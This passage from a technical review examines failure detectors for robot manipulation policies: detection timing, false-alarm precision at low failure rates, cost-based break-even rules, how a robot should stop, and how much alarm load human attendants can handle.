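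The researchers ran the policy again for every change, because a robot may succeed with one wording and fail with another. They trained the network on the new rollouts, which include successes on cluttered tables, so it can learn that clutter alone doesn't mean failure. They also used the new rollouts in calibration, so the threshold reflects the scores of successes under both ordinary and changed conditions. For training in simulation, they skipped rollouts in which the gripper's path nearly repeated one they already had.

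The detectors were also tested under other changes, which on the physical arm included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, averaged over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%.

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, robot | π0-FAST, robot |
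|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Contrast sets in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast sets in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Contrast sets improved scores in every column, mostly through their use in training. But for π0 on the physical arm, raising an alarm on every rollout would have earned a higher F1 score than any of the detectors did. This is partly because constant alarms get a high F1 score when more than half of the rollouts fail, but it also shows how weak the detectors were in that setting.

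Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms. With contrast sets in both training and calibration, this area rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation and from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA. On the physical arm it rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. They measured the area only over the thresholds they tried, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the detector did worse than guessing, and the figures aren't comparable with the AUROCs of other detectors. After a correction for testing many comparisons, all the gains were statistically significant except OpenVLA's, which was the largest.

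A factory would want a much lower false-alarm target than most of those in the average. At a 5% target, SAFE had an F1 of 0.15 and SAFECAST 0.24 for π0 on the physical arm, so both must have missed most of the failures. Using contrast sets only in training gave 0.41, while using them only in calibration lowered the score to 0.13. Successes under changed conditions probably get higher failure scores, so including them in calibration raises the alarm threshold and lets more failures through. There was also little calibration data, with only 14 ordinary successes and 9 from contrast sets.

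Two further results may matter more in practice. In simulation, combining changed scenes with changed instructions worked better than using either alone. And a network trained on simulated rollouts and calibrated on real contrast sets beat one that used only the small set of real rollouts, an approach that could save a lot of robot time. The method depends on someone guessing which changes will occur. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may do worse under other changes, and that contrast sets don't restore the conformal guarantee when conditions shift.

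### Faults that mislead both the policy and the detector

Suppose a policy's image encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a black screw in its hole and for the empty hole. If the screw is missing, the policy continues as if it were there. A detector that relies on those numbers can't detect the failure, however well it is trained and its threshold is set.

Many detectors reuse the policy's encoder, even though this means they can lose the same details as the policy. Römer and colleagues did so in FIPER because anomalies in the encoder's output are more relevant to the policy's behaviour than anomalies in the raw image, and because using an already trained encoder let them train the rest of the detector on very few rollouts.

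A second detector catches no extra failures when the same fault makes both detectors miss them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Two detectors that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if one greasy camera lens caused all the misses of both.

The results in *CheckVLA* suggest that two signals can miss failures nearly independently. Its world model uses a separate image encoder that plays no part in controlling the robot. The policy's signal missed 74% of failures and the world model's missed 35%. If those misses were unrelated, both signals would miss about 26% of failures, close to the actual 25%. This is encouraging, but the results come from a simulator, which has no greasy lenses or loose camera mounts. The world model and the policy also use the same camera views, so an arm that blocks the view of a part hides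 it from both.

A different kind of sensor protects better against such faults. For example, grease on a camera lens doesn't affect a screwdriver's torque reading. The torque sensor also misses some failures, as the missing screws in the 2025 factory-task experiment showed, but it is less likely to miss the same ones as the camera.

### The point of no return

A detector can recognise a failure correctly but too late. Suppose a robot grips a cup off-centre at 4 seconds, and the cup starts to slip at 6 seconds and hits the floor at 7. An alarm at 5 seconds leaves time to put the cup down, but one at 6.9 seconds probably doesn't.

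*ProTracer* (2026) defines the failure onset as the moment an attempt leaves a workable course for good. In the example, that is the bad grip at 4 seconds. If the robot had noticed and gripped the cup again, the bad grip would not have been an onset, so nobody can be sure of the onset until the attempt is over. Park and colleagues instead mark the start of a failure at the first irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behaviour. This can come later, so an alarm that looks prompt by their definition could be too late to help.

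The other important moment is the point of no return, after which no available repair works. It depends on the repairs as well as the task, since a robot that can only stop has less time than one that can tighten its grip. For *RoboRecover* (2026), people searched failed attempts for the last stable state before the robot got stuck for good. This was usually neither the first odd-looking frame nor the last one.

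*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the point of no return, the last moment at which an emergency stop could still prevent a failure. A UR5 arm carried a box on a flat tray at full speed, and the attempt failed if the box fell off. After each fall, the researchers repeated the motion and triggered an emergency stop halfway to the moment of the fall. If the box stayed on, they tried a later stop next, and if it fell, an earlier one, halving the interval each time until they found the point of no return. They did this on the physical robot as well as in simulation, which took a great deal of labour.

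PREFAIL uses two cameras to estimate how far the box has moved relative to the tray. A network combines this estimate with the images, the joint positions and speeds, and its own recent risk estimates. It learns to output a risk of 0.5 at the last moment when stopping is still useful and 1 when the box falls.

The best version of PREFAIL judged 96% of 254 physical runs correctly, with late alarms counted as errors. Ten versions of FAIL-Detect flagged every run, so they caught every failure, but only about half of their alarms were correct. These detectors may be poorly suited to full-speed motion, since their developers tested them on slower work. PREFAIL handles only one object at a time and may lose track of it in poor light or when something blocks the view.

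Shangguan and colleagues wanted short cycle times, so they preferred alarms to come as late as was safe. On average, PREFAIL's alarms came 93% of the way to the last useful moment. If that moment is 0.8 seconds into the motion, the margin is about 0.06 seconds, far too short for a person to respond. The researchers therefore used the risk estimate to slow the arm automatically. One motion that would otherwise have dropped the box at 0.86 seconds finished safely in 1.3 seconds, compared with a planned 1.2. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

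Liu and colleagues applied a similar test to longer household tasks. They pushed objects, pushed the robot's base or briefly shifted its joints, or moved an object the robot needed. An alarm counted as timely if it came after the onset and left the robot time to start a new plan before the point of no return. They found that point by trying a set of repairs. All the detectors below had a false-alarm target of 5% and came close to it.

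| Detector | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 78% |
| Policy's activations, read when it plans | 69% |
| Disagreement between sampled plans | 65% |
| World model that ignores the robot's movements | 49% |
| World model trained with movements and results mismatched | 38% |

The last two rows show how much CheckVLA gains from information about what the robot is trying to do. Part of its lead over the activations comes from using newer information, since the activations date from when the policy made its plan, which may have been several seconds earlier. When the researchers recomputed the activations for every new image, the share of failures caught in time rose to 73%, but this took far too much computing to use on a working robot.

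CheckVLA did somewhat worse on failures that nobody had provoked, catching 70% of the 186 such failures in time. It also did worse on unfamiliar disturbances. When the researchers left one kind of disturbance out of training, the share of failures from that kind caught in time fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. Heavy disturbances were easier to detect than light ones but much harder to repair.

The typical timely alarm left 1.3 seconds to spare after the 0.3 seconds the robot needed to make a new plan. The robot completed 56% of the disturbed attempts with instant replanning, 48% with the normal delay and 31% with a one-second delay. That last result was slightly worse than if the robot had ignored the alarm and waited for its next regular plan. The robot kept moving during the delay. A robot cell that calls a person can avoid this by stopping at once, but stopping doesn't help with a cup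 that is already slipping, and a person needs more than a second to reach the robot.

Among 140 disturbed attempts that failed despite CheckVLA, 31% involved a missed alarm or one too late to be useful. In another 24%, the situation was beyond repair before the new plan could start. Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA only in simulation.

In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a physical robot packed reels while a detector watched for failures and triggered ready-made recovery routines. The detector caught 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. The two unsuccessful recoveries would still count as correct detections in an ordinary accuracy test.

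### How whole-rollout measures hide late alarms

Römer and colleagues point out that if an alarm at any point in a failed rollout counts as a correct detection, a detector could score very well by classifying each rollout only at the last moment.

A detector could distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones without looking at the robot, because failed rollouts tend to last longer. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful rollouts on one set of tasks took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones took 28. The number of steps alone separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. *EgoOddball* (2026) gives a similar example from a physical robot pushing a chair, a task that Römer and colleagues also used. All the successes ended between steps 12 and 24, and all the failures ended between steps 40 and 84. A timer set to go off at step 25 would catch every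 failure without a false alarm, but only after every successful attempt had already finished.

Römer and colleagues account for late detection by giving less credit for later alarms. A correct alarm 30% of the way through the maximum time earns 0.7 points instead of 1. FIPER scored 0.65 on this measure, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The measure is still flawed because it gives the most credit for an alarm at the very start, when nothing may have gone wrong yet and the alarm is only a guess.

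Measuring from the failure onset avoids this problem. *ReAP* (2026) took this approach on simulated tasks, using approximate onset times from a vision-language model. With OpenVLA as the policy, FIPER had higher balanced accuracy than a version of SAFE and would have ranked above it on accuracy alone, but FIPER tended to raise its alarms after the onset. The SAFE version warned earlier but caught a limited share of the failures.

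If nobody has marked when the failures began, researchers can limit the comparison to rollouts that are still running at a given moment. At step 20, for example, they would leave out the successes that had already finished and check whether the score separates the remaining successes from the failures. A timer cannot separate the two groups, because all the remaining rollouts have run for the same length of time. The comparison becomes less reliable at later steps, when only a few slow successes are left.

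## False alarms: how many to expect and when they outweigh the benefit

Researchers usually test failure detectors on robots that fail often, because they need failures to detect. A production robot may fail once in 50 cycles, or much less often. Most of the detector's alarms may then be false, even if its error rates stay the same.

### What share of alarms are real

Suppose a robot cell runs 1,000 cycles and 2% of them fail. The detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful cycles. It catches 18 of the 20 failures, misses 2, and flags 49 of the 980 successes. The operator answers 67 calls, and only 27% are about a real failure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, there would be about 5 false alarms instead of 49, and 79% of calls would be about a real failure.

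The general formula for alarm precision, on which Podolinsky and colleagues based their guarantee for VLA-TuG, is

precision = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of cycles that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

d and f describe the detector, and π describes the robot. If engineers make the robot more reliable without changing the detector, a smaller share of the detector's alarms will be real. The table uses the same detector throughout, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

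| Cycles that fail | Correct alarms per 1,000 cycles | False alarms per 1,000 cycles | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.6% | 5.4 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 50 | 0.2% |

The last two rows match failure rates from real production lines. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfenced two-armed robot that inserted and soldered motor cables for just over five hours and failed in 2 of 324 operations, or 0.6%. The detector in the table would have raised about 16 false alarms in that time, one every 19 minutes. That might be bearable, since a worker already came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload parts.

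The false alarms in the 0.01% row would be much harder to tolerate. According to *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, several AgiBot robots handled 17,625 units on an electronics inspection line in June 2026 with a 99.99% success rate, which implies about two failures. The same detector would have raised about 880 false alarms in about 64 hours of work, or 14 an hour.

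Other fields have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that most collision warnings in cars can be false even when the sensor is good, because collisions are rare. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* describes an experiment in which people used a warning system while controlling an industrial process. Skilled operators prevent more of the events that should trigger a warning, so a larger share of the warnings they get are false.

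When failures are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching extra failures. In the 2% example, catching all 20 failures would raise precision only from 27% to 29%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins. But very low false-alarm rates are hard to calibrate. For half of all alarms to be real when 0.01% of cycles fail, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, and setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires roughly 11,000 successful rollouts.

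A second check can filter out false alarms before anyone is called. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) describes a hypothetical cargo scanner with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. About 1% of items contain a threat, so only 15% of alarms are real. If a more complex scanner then examines just the flagged items, the share of alarms that are real rises to 78%, but the two scanners together miss 12 threats in 100 instead of 10.

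In a robot cell, the second check might be a vision-language model that looks at the scene while the robot holds still. If it had the same error rates as Cazares's second scanner, it would pass on 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms and nearly all of the 18 correct alarms, so 88% of calls for help would be correct. In practice, the second check would probably do worse, especially if it used the same camera as the first.

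### When a call is worth making

A detector with low precision can still be useful if false alarms are cheap and failures are expensive. Let p be the probability that the current attempt will fail without help. Let C be the cost of a needless call, and L the loss that a timely call avoids, after subtracting the cost of the call itself. Calling saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it pays on average if

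p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If a needless call wastes 2 minutes of production and a timely one saves 10, the robot should call when the probability of failure exceeds 2/12, or 17%. In the 1,000-cycle example, the 18 correct alarms would save 180 minutes and the 49 false ones would waste 98, a net gain of 82 minutes. If a timely call saved only 4 minutes, the probability would have to exceed 33%. The same detector's alarms would then save 72 minutes and waste 98, a net loss of 26 minutes.

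Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and notes that the costs can be time or the severity of an illness as well as money. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, it would be a mistake to count the operator's walk to the robot only when the alarm is false.

The rule requires an actual probability of failure, which a detector's score usually isn't. Suppose half of the rollouts used to train a detector were failures, and a score of 0.7 correctly meant a 70% chance of failure in that data. The odds of failure at that score were 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. In a cell where 2% of cycles fail, successes outnumber failures by 49 to 1 rather than equaling them, so the odds at the same score are 49 times lower. The score then means a 4.5% chance of failure, well below the 17% needed in the example. This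 correction, which Elkan proves in general form, assumes that successes and failures each look the same as they did in training.

The saving L also depends on whether help would work. If nobody can rescue the part, a call may save little even when failure is certain. *Calibration Is Not Control (2026)* tests this with software agents built on language models. The researchers returned an agent to the same point several times and tried each possible response. When the failure score was above 0.7, the best response was to intervene in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%. Converting the scores into accurate probabilities did not improve the decisions, because two attempts with the same chance of failing could need different responses.

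An intervention can also ruin an attempt that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Intervention Paradox*, also with language-model agents. On simulated household tasks, warnings rescued about 12% of one agent's failing attempts but disrupted about 56% of its successful ones. By the same kind of calculation as above, the warnings could help only if the agent failed more than 56 / (56 + 12), or 82%, of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and the best-supported result was a 2.8-percentage-point gain in its success rate. On question-answering tasks, where another agent succeeded more often, interventions lowered its success rate by about 26 points, although the failure detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94.

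Robots have similar problems. In *Body and Soul*, a supervising model rescued at least 35 of 85 failed attempts, but it also intervened in 11 attempts that the robot had completed without supervision and failed with it. In one of them, the model told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide when a tunnel-exploring robot should alert a remote operator. The network predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much the operator's advice would add. This improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot.

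### Restarting failed attempts from saved states

Normally, nobody can observe how the same robot attempt ends both with and without an intervention. *RESCUE*, published in October 2026, used a simulator to do this. The study ran 1,562 ordinary attempts with two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and 262 of the attempts failed. It saved the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted the simulation from these saved states 128,340 times.

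They tried two responses. In the first, the policy carried on. In the second, a fixed script made the robot pause, put down anything it was holding, and back away before the policy resumed. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the restarts differ, so the policy could succeed from a state where it had previously failed.

The researchers called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from there was at least 50%. They started with four restarts for each combination of state and response, and increased this to 16 where the result was close. The table shows the number of failed attempts that had at least one recoverable state.

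| Policy and tasks | Failed attempts | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, changed conditions | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, changed conditions | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderately weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strongly weakened | 87 | 51 | 41 |

Whether an attempt is recoverable therefore depends on the response as well as the robot's state. In the first row, the script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures, but neither response could recover 32 of the 66. The script did harm overall for the two weakened versions, whose movements the researchers had made noisier.

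When OpenVLA-OFT carried on under changed conditions, the last recoverable state typically came early, at step 44 of 220. That was about 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the robot dropped the object, in runs where those events happened. More than half of every detector's alarms came too late for the robot to succeed by carrying on. But random alarms were also late about 73% of the time in the OpenVLA-OFT tests, so late alarms don't prove that a detector was worse than chance.

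### The break-even false-alarm rate

An alarm can still save time after recovery has become impossible, because the robot can stop and start again. The researchers calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before this stops being worthwhile. They measured all costs in resets, where one reset means clearing the scene for a fresh attempt, and priced a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a reset. With slightly simplified notation, the break-even rate is

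f* = π / (1 − π) × d × c × (T − t) / (1 − c × w + A)

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT under changed conditions. The detector raises an alarm when the gripper moves a centimetre or less between planning steps for too long.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π | Share of attempts that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 resets |
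| T | Step at which a failed attempt ends | 220 |
| t | Average step of a correct alarm | 133 |
| w | Steps a falsely stopped attempt still needed | 54 |
| A | Average cost of completing the task from a fresh start, with no detector | 0.297 resets |

The formula's numerator is what early stops save, and its denominator is what a false alarm adds. Catching a failure saves 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds one reset and a fresh start, minus the 54 steps the robot skips, for a total of 1.24 resets. The break-even false-alarm rate is 1.01%, but the detector's actual rate was 7.25%, so using it added the equivalent of 0.084 resets to each completed task, an increase of 28%.

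The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. A false alarm added 1.24 resets and a correct one saved 0.09, so at least 93% of alarms would have to be real to avoid adding resets overall. About 66% were real, although that share would look respectable in an ordinary detection test.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8 to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came. These rates are low because all 262 failures were attempts that ran out of time. They needed a reset with or without an alarm, so an alarm could save at most the time left in the attempt.

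### Detectors with good scores that raised costs

The researchers tested 15 combinations of detector and set of attempts. The detectors included the lack-of-progress detector, measures of jerky movement and of disagreement between plans, and networks like *SAFE*. The researchers checked each combination on five common measures of accuracy or timing. The detectors passed 61 of the 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations clearly reduced costs compared with never intervening. The checks overlap, so they are not independent tests.

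The detectors failed for different reasons. The lack-of-progress detector was usually late. One of the SAFE-like networks ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks, against a target of 5%, and it added about 0.5 resets to each completed task. The disagreement detector for π0.5 raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successful attempts, but its harm appeared to slightly outweigh its benefit. For OpenVLA-OFT, a simple timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 came closer to breaking even than the lack-of-progress detector did.

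Responding to an alarm by running the recovery script instead of resetting cut the extra overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but this still wasn't enough for a clear saving on the two main sets of tasks. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise overhead, five of eight combinations of detector and response raised no alarms. In the most promising result, a SAFE-like detector saved about 0.04 resets per completed task in one test with a weakened robot that failed in 34% of attempts.

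### What changes with human help and possible harm

These results depend heavily on how much a false alarm wastes. In *RESCUE*, a false alarm throws away a good attempt, whereas a person who answers one could look at the robot and let it continue. If that look counted as 0.2 resets, the break-even rate for the lack-of-progress detector would rise from 1% to 6.3%, just below its actual rate of 7.25%. A person might also rescue failures that the script could not.

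The burden of calling a person can be measured, although *RESCUE* uses chosen values for it rather than measurements from a working cell. In *Practice Is Not Free (2026)*, a robot practised a task under two rules. Under the rule that limited retries, it asked for help twice as often per success, and human time per success was 10.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 under the other rule. Most of that human time had causes other than the rule, and the sessions lasted only 51 minutes in total.

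A robot can handle some alarms without human help. In the motor cell that Kim and colleagues describe, a force sensor detects when a cable gets stuck, and the robot pulls it back a few millimetres and tries again. False alarms matter much less when the response takes so little effort.

The simulated failures also hurt nobody and broke nothing. Suppose each failure causes an average harm of H resets, and a correct alarm always comes early enough to prevent it. H then adds to the saving from each correct alarm. It also makes a false alarm more expensive, because the fresh attempt might fail and cause harm too:

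f* = π / (1 − π) × d × (c × (T − t) + H) / (1 − c × w + A + π / (1 − π) × H)

If one failure in 1,000 caused an injury, and the injury counted as 10,000 resets, H would be 10. The table applies the formula to the lack-of-progress detector. In the last column, the failure rate is lowered to 2%, and A also falls because fewer attempts need repeating. The other inputs stay the same.

| Average harm per failure (H) | Break-even rate, 13.7% of attempts fail | Break-even rate, 2% of attempts fail |
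|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 1 reset | 11% | 1.8% |
| 10 resets | 50% | 14% |
| 100 resets | 82% | 58% |

The detector would break even at its actual false-alarm rate if the average harm were only 0.6 resets. So *RESCUE* is good evidence that stopping early to save time is rarely worthwhile when the robot is fairly reliable, but it provides little evidence about failures that damage equipment or injure people. The break-even false-alarm rate never exceeds 88%, the share of failures that the detector catches, however large the harm. At that rate, the detector would flag successes as often as failures, so its alarms would carry no information.

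The high rates in the table allow too many false alarms if answering an alarm is dangerous, as it was for the workers who entered robot cells to clear faults. If each needless visit carried a risk as bad as one reset, the 14% in the table would fall to about 8%. People may also stop responding when too many alarms are false. Roulston and Smith modelled this for weather warnings in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004). In one case, they found it best to warn only at a probability of about 30% or more, although costs alone would have justified a warning at 1%.

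Breaking even also means only that the detector is no worse than having none. In 1,000 attempts with a 2% failure rate, this detector would still miss two or three failures. If each miss does as much harm as 100 resets on average, those misses would do as much harm as about 240 resets, however many false alarms the operator was willing to accept.

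## What happens after the alarm: the robot's stop and the person's response

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot and the person both respond well. The robot responds first, often within a fraction of a second, and then has to remain in a safe state until the person arrives.

### What the robot does while it waits

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a robot partway through a physical action can create risks of its own. The best response therefore depends on what the robot is doing when the alarm sounds.

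| Response | When it helps | When it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The gripper has a firm hold on the part | The part is slipping, or the arm is pressing on somebody |
| Retreat | The arm has clear space behind it | The part is still attached to something, or somebody is standing behind the arm |
| Open the gripper | The part is resting on a table | The part is hanging over somebody, or is under tension |
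| Cut the power | The arm is moving out of control | The gripper needs power to keep its hold |

A robot that stops halfway through a lift leaves the load hanging, and a vacuum gripper may drop it if it loses power. A stretched cable stores energy, so it can whip back when the gripper opens. A sudden stop can also throw a box off a tray when a gentler stop would have kept it on.

The hardest case is a person pinned against a fixture. Most industrial arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, so cutting the power stops the arm from pushing harder but may leave the person clamped. The arm could free them by backing away, but only in the right direction, which a detector that tracks the task can't determine. Rescuers need a way to move the arm by hand, and must support it because it may sag when they release a brake.

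Engineers therefore have to choose a response for each phase of the task. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking which exits the existing controls define, then interrupting the robot at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. His advice is for robots that lose their authorisation to act, but the same test would suit a robot that stops for a failure alarm.

The robot also needs a fallback in case nobody responds. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck must stay safe even if no remote specialist answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) criticizes such plans for assuming that the vehicle can reach a safe place without human guidance. Robot arms have a similar problem, because putting a part down safely may require the same skill that has just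 failed.

### From noticing to restarting

Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* breaks an operator's response in a chemical plant into five steps: notice the alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, do it, and check that it worked. In a robot cell, the person also has to stop the machine with its safety functions before reaching in, and be out of the way before it restarts. The fatal accident in Alabama happened because a robot restarted while workers were still clearing a fault.

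Investigation can take up most of the time a person spends responding to an alarm. Hollifield contrasts a stopped pump, which an operator simply restarts, with a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. An operator can handle several stopped pumps in ten minutes but perhaps only a few such tanks in an hour. A failure detector's alarm is often like the tank alarm, because a high score doesn't identify the cause.

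Few published studies report how long people take to respond. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes robots that push their way through cluttered scenes with a person's guidance. The system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input. Having one person guide four robots at once saved a lot of that person's time, but planning took slightly longer and the success rate fell.

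Driverless-car companies publish a different figure, the delay on the connection to remote staff. Waymo (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to look at the scene and decide. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their staff step in.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people step in without an alarm. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels and to help it once in each. The robot always got stuck at a planned point, and the reference time for stepping in was 10 seconds later. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself. Waiting is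 useful if a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but not if it is losing its grip on a part. The choice of tunnel affected the timing more than experience did, and only five participants counted as experienced.

People can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The incident shows that a correct stop can fail to prevent a mistake, though one case doesn't give an error rate. When Senator Markey questioned the driverless-car companies the following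 month, they all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed it.

After the person helps, control has to return to the robot. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a procedure for remote driving in which the operator brings the vehicle to a safe state, requests autonomous driving, and keeps watching until the connection ends. Someone who has just freed a jammed part has the same reason to watch the robot's next few movements, but from outside the cell.

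### One person, several cells

How long a robot waits depends on how busy the person is. At the earlier example's rate of 67 alarms per 1,000 cycles, a cell with one-minute cycles raises about 4 alarms an hour. If each alarm takes 3 minutes to handle, including the walk, the cell occupies one person about 20% of the time.

Four such cells would occupy the person 80% of the time, which seems to leave some to spare. But alarms come at random and some take longer than others, so queues form. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) notes the similarity between sharing human help among robots and problems in queueing theory. In the simplest queue, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times, the mean wait is

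wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average handling time and u is the share of time the person is busy. For four cells, this gives 3 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 12 minutes. About 11% of alarms would wait more than half an hour.

The formula assumes that a cell keeps raising alarms while it waits, as it might if its other robots were still working. If the whole cell stops instead, it can't add to the queue, and the waits are much shorter. The table shows both cases, with 4 alarms per hour of running time in each cell.

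| Cells per person | Mean wait if cells keep running | Mean wait if cells stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 4 | 12 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 5 | Grows without limit | 3.0 minutes |

The shorter waits come with lower production. With four cells that stop, each is idle about 25% of the time, compared with 17% if each had its own attendant.

Fewer false alarms would shorten the wait. If the four cells that keep running raised half as many alarms, the mean wait would fall from 12 minutes to 2.

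Another option is to let people take over robots remotely, which reduces the walking. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots on real tasks, two people supervise twelve robots. One wears a virtual-reality headset and takes over robots remotely. The other stays on the floor, resets the robots, and uses a portable keyboard to request a takeover when a robot seems about to fail. Remote helpers for driverless cars each cover far more vehicles. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That ratio can work only if most cars rarely need help.

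### How many alarms a person can handle

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with too many alarms for decades. The main standards are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, which the IEC last revised in *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, give these guide figures as co-chairs of the ISA-18.2 committee:

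| Average alarms per hour for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Very likely acceptable |
| About 12 | The most an operator can manage |
| More than 30 | Very likely too many |

These limits come largely from the experience of companies on the standards committees, according to Emerson, a maker of control systems. Dunn and Sands say that not everyone agrees with the limits and that they vary with the complexity of the response. The limits may be lower for robot cells, since a control-room operator can often respond without leaving the console. The four cells in the staffing example would raise 16 alarms an hour, which is too many even by the plant limits.

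A low average alarm rate can also hide dangerous bursts. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, in which two bursts produced 252 alarms in a total of 70 minutes. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage effectively, such as more than ten in ten minutes. In a factory, new lighting or a bad batch of parts could set off the detectors in several robot cells at once.

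Dunn and Sands write that needless alarms desensitise operators, who may then fail to respond to a real one. They describe operators who acknowledge repeating alarms with their backs to the console. Hollifield adds that overloaded operators have to ignore some alarms. Both accounts rest on long experience in plants rather than on controlled experiments, so they don't show how many false alarms would make a robot attendant respond more slowly.

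Some of the remedies would also apply to robot cells. If a failure score hovers around the threshold, the alarm may switch on and off repeatedly. Dunn and Sands say that keeping an alarm active for 60 seconds after the signal returns to normal turns a cluster of alarms into one. They would also remove any alarm that needs no response, which often eliminates half of a plant's alarms. For each remaining alarm, operators should know the probable cause, the action to take, and what will happen if they do nothing. Most failure detectors provide only a score, so somebody would have to work out this information separately.

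A detector that is usually right creates the opposite problem, over-reliance. If it catches nearly every failure, the attendant has little reason to keep watching, so a failure it misses may go unnoticed for longer. The closest evidence comes from a pilot test in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024). Operators listened to a conversation between a person and an automated system and were told to take over if the conversation broke down. Nearly half never did, even after long silences. The researchers later added a prompt. They suspected that the failure to take over was partly due to reluctance to interrupt a conversation, which wouldn't apply to a robot arm. The test also didn't include a detector that people had learned to trust. Still, it suggests that a supervising person can't be relied on to catch failures the detector misses.

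### Setting a budget for human help

One way to avoid too many calls is to decide first how much help is available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor choose the share of time steps at which the robot should request help, then sets its thresholds to match.

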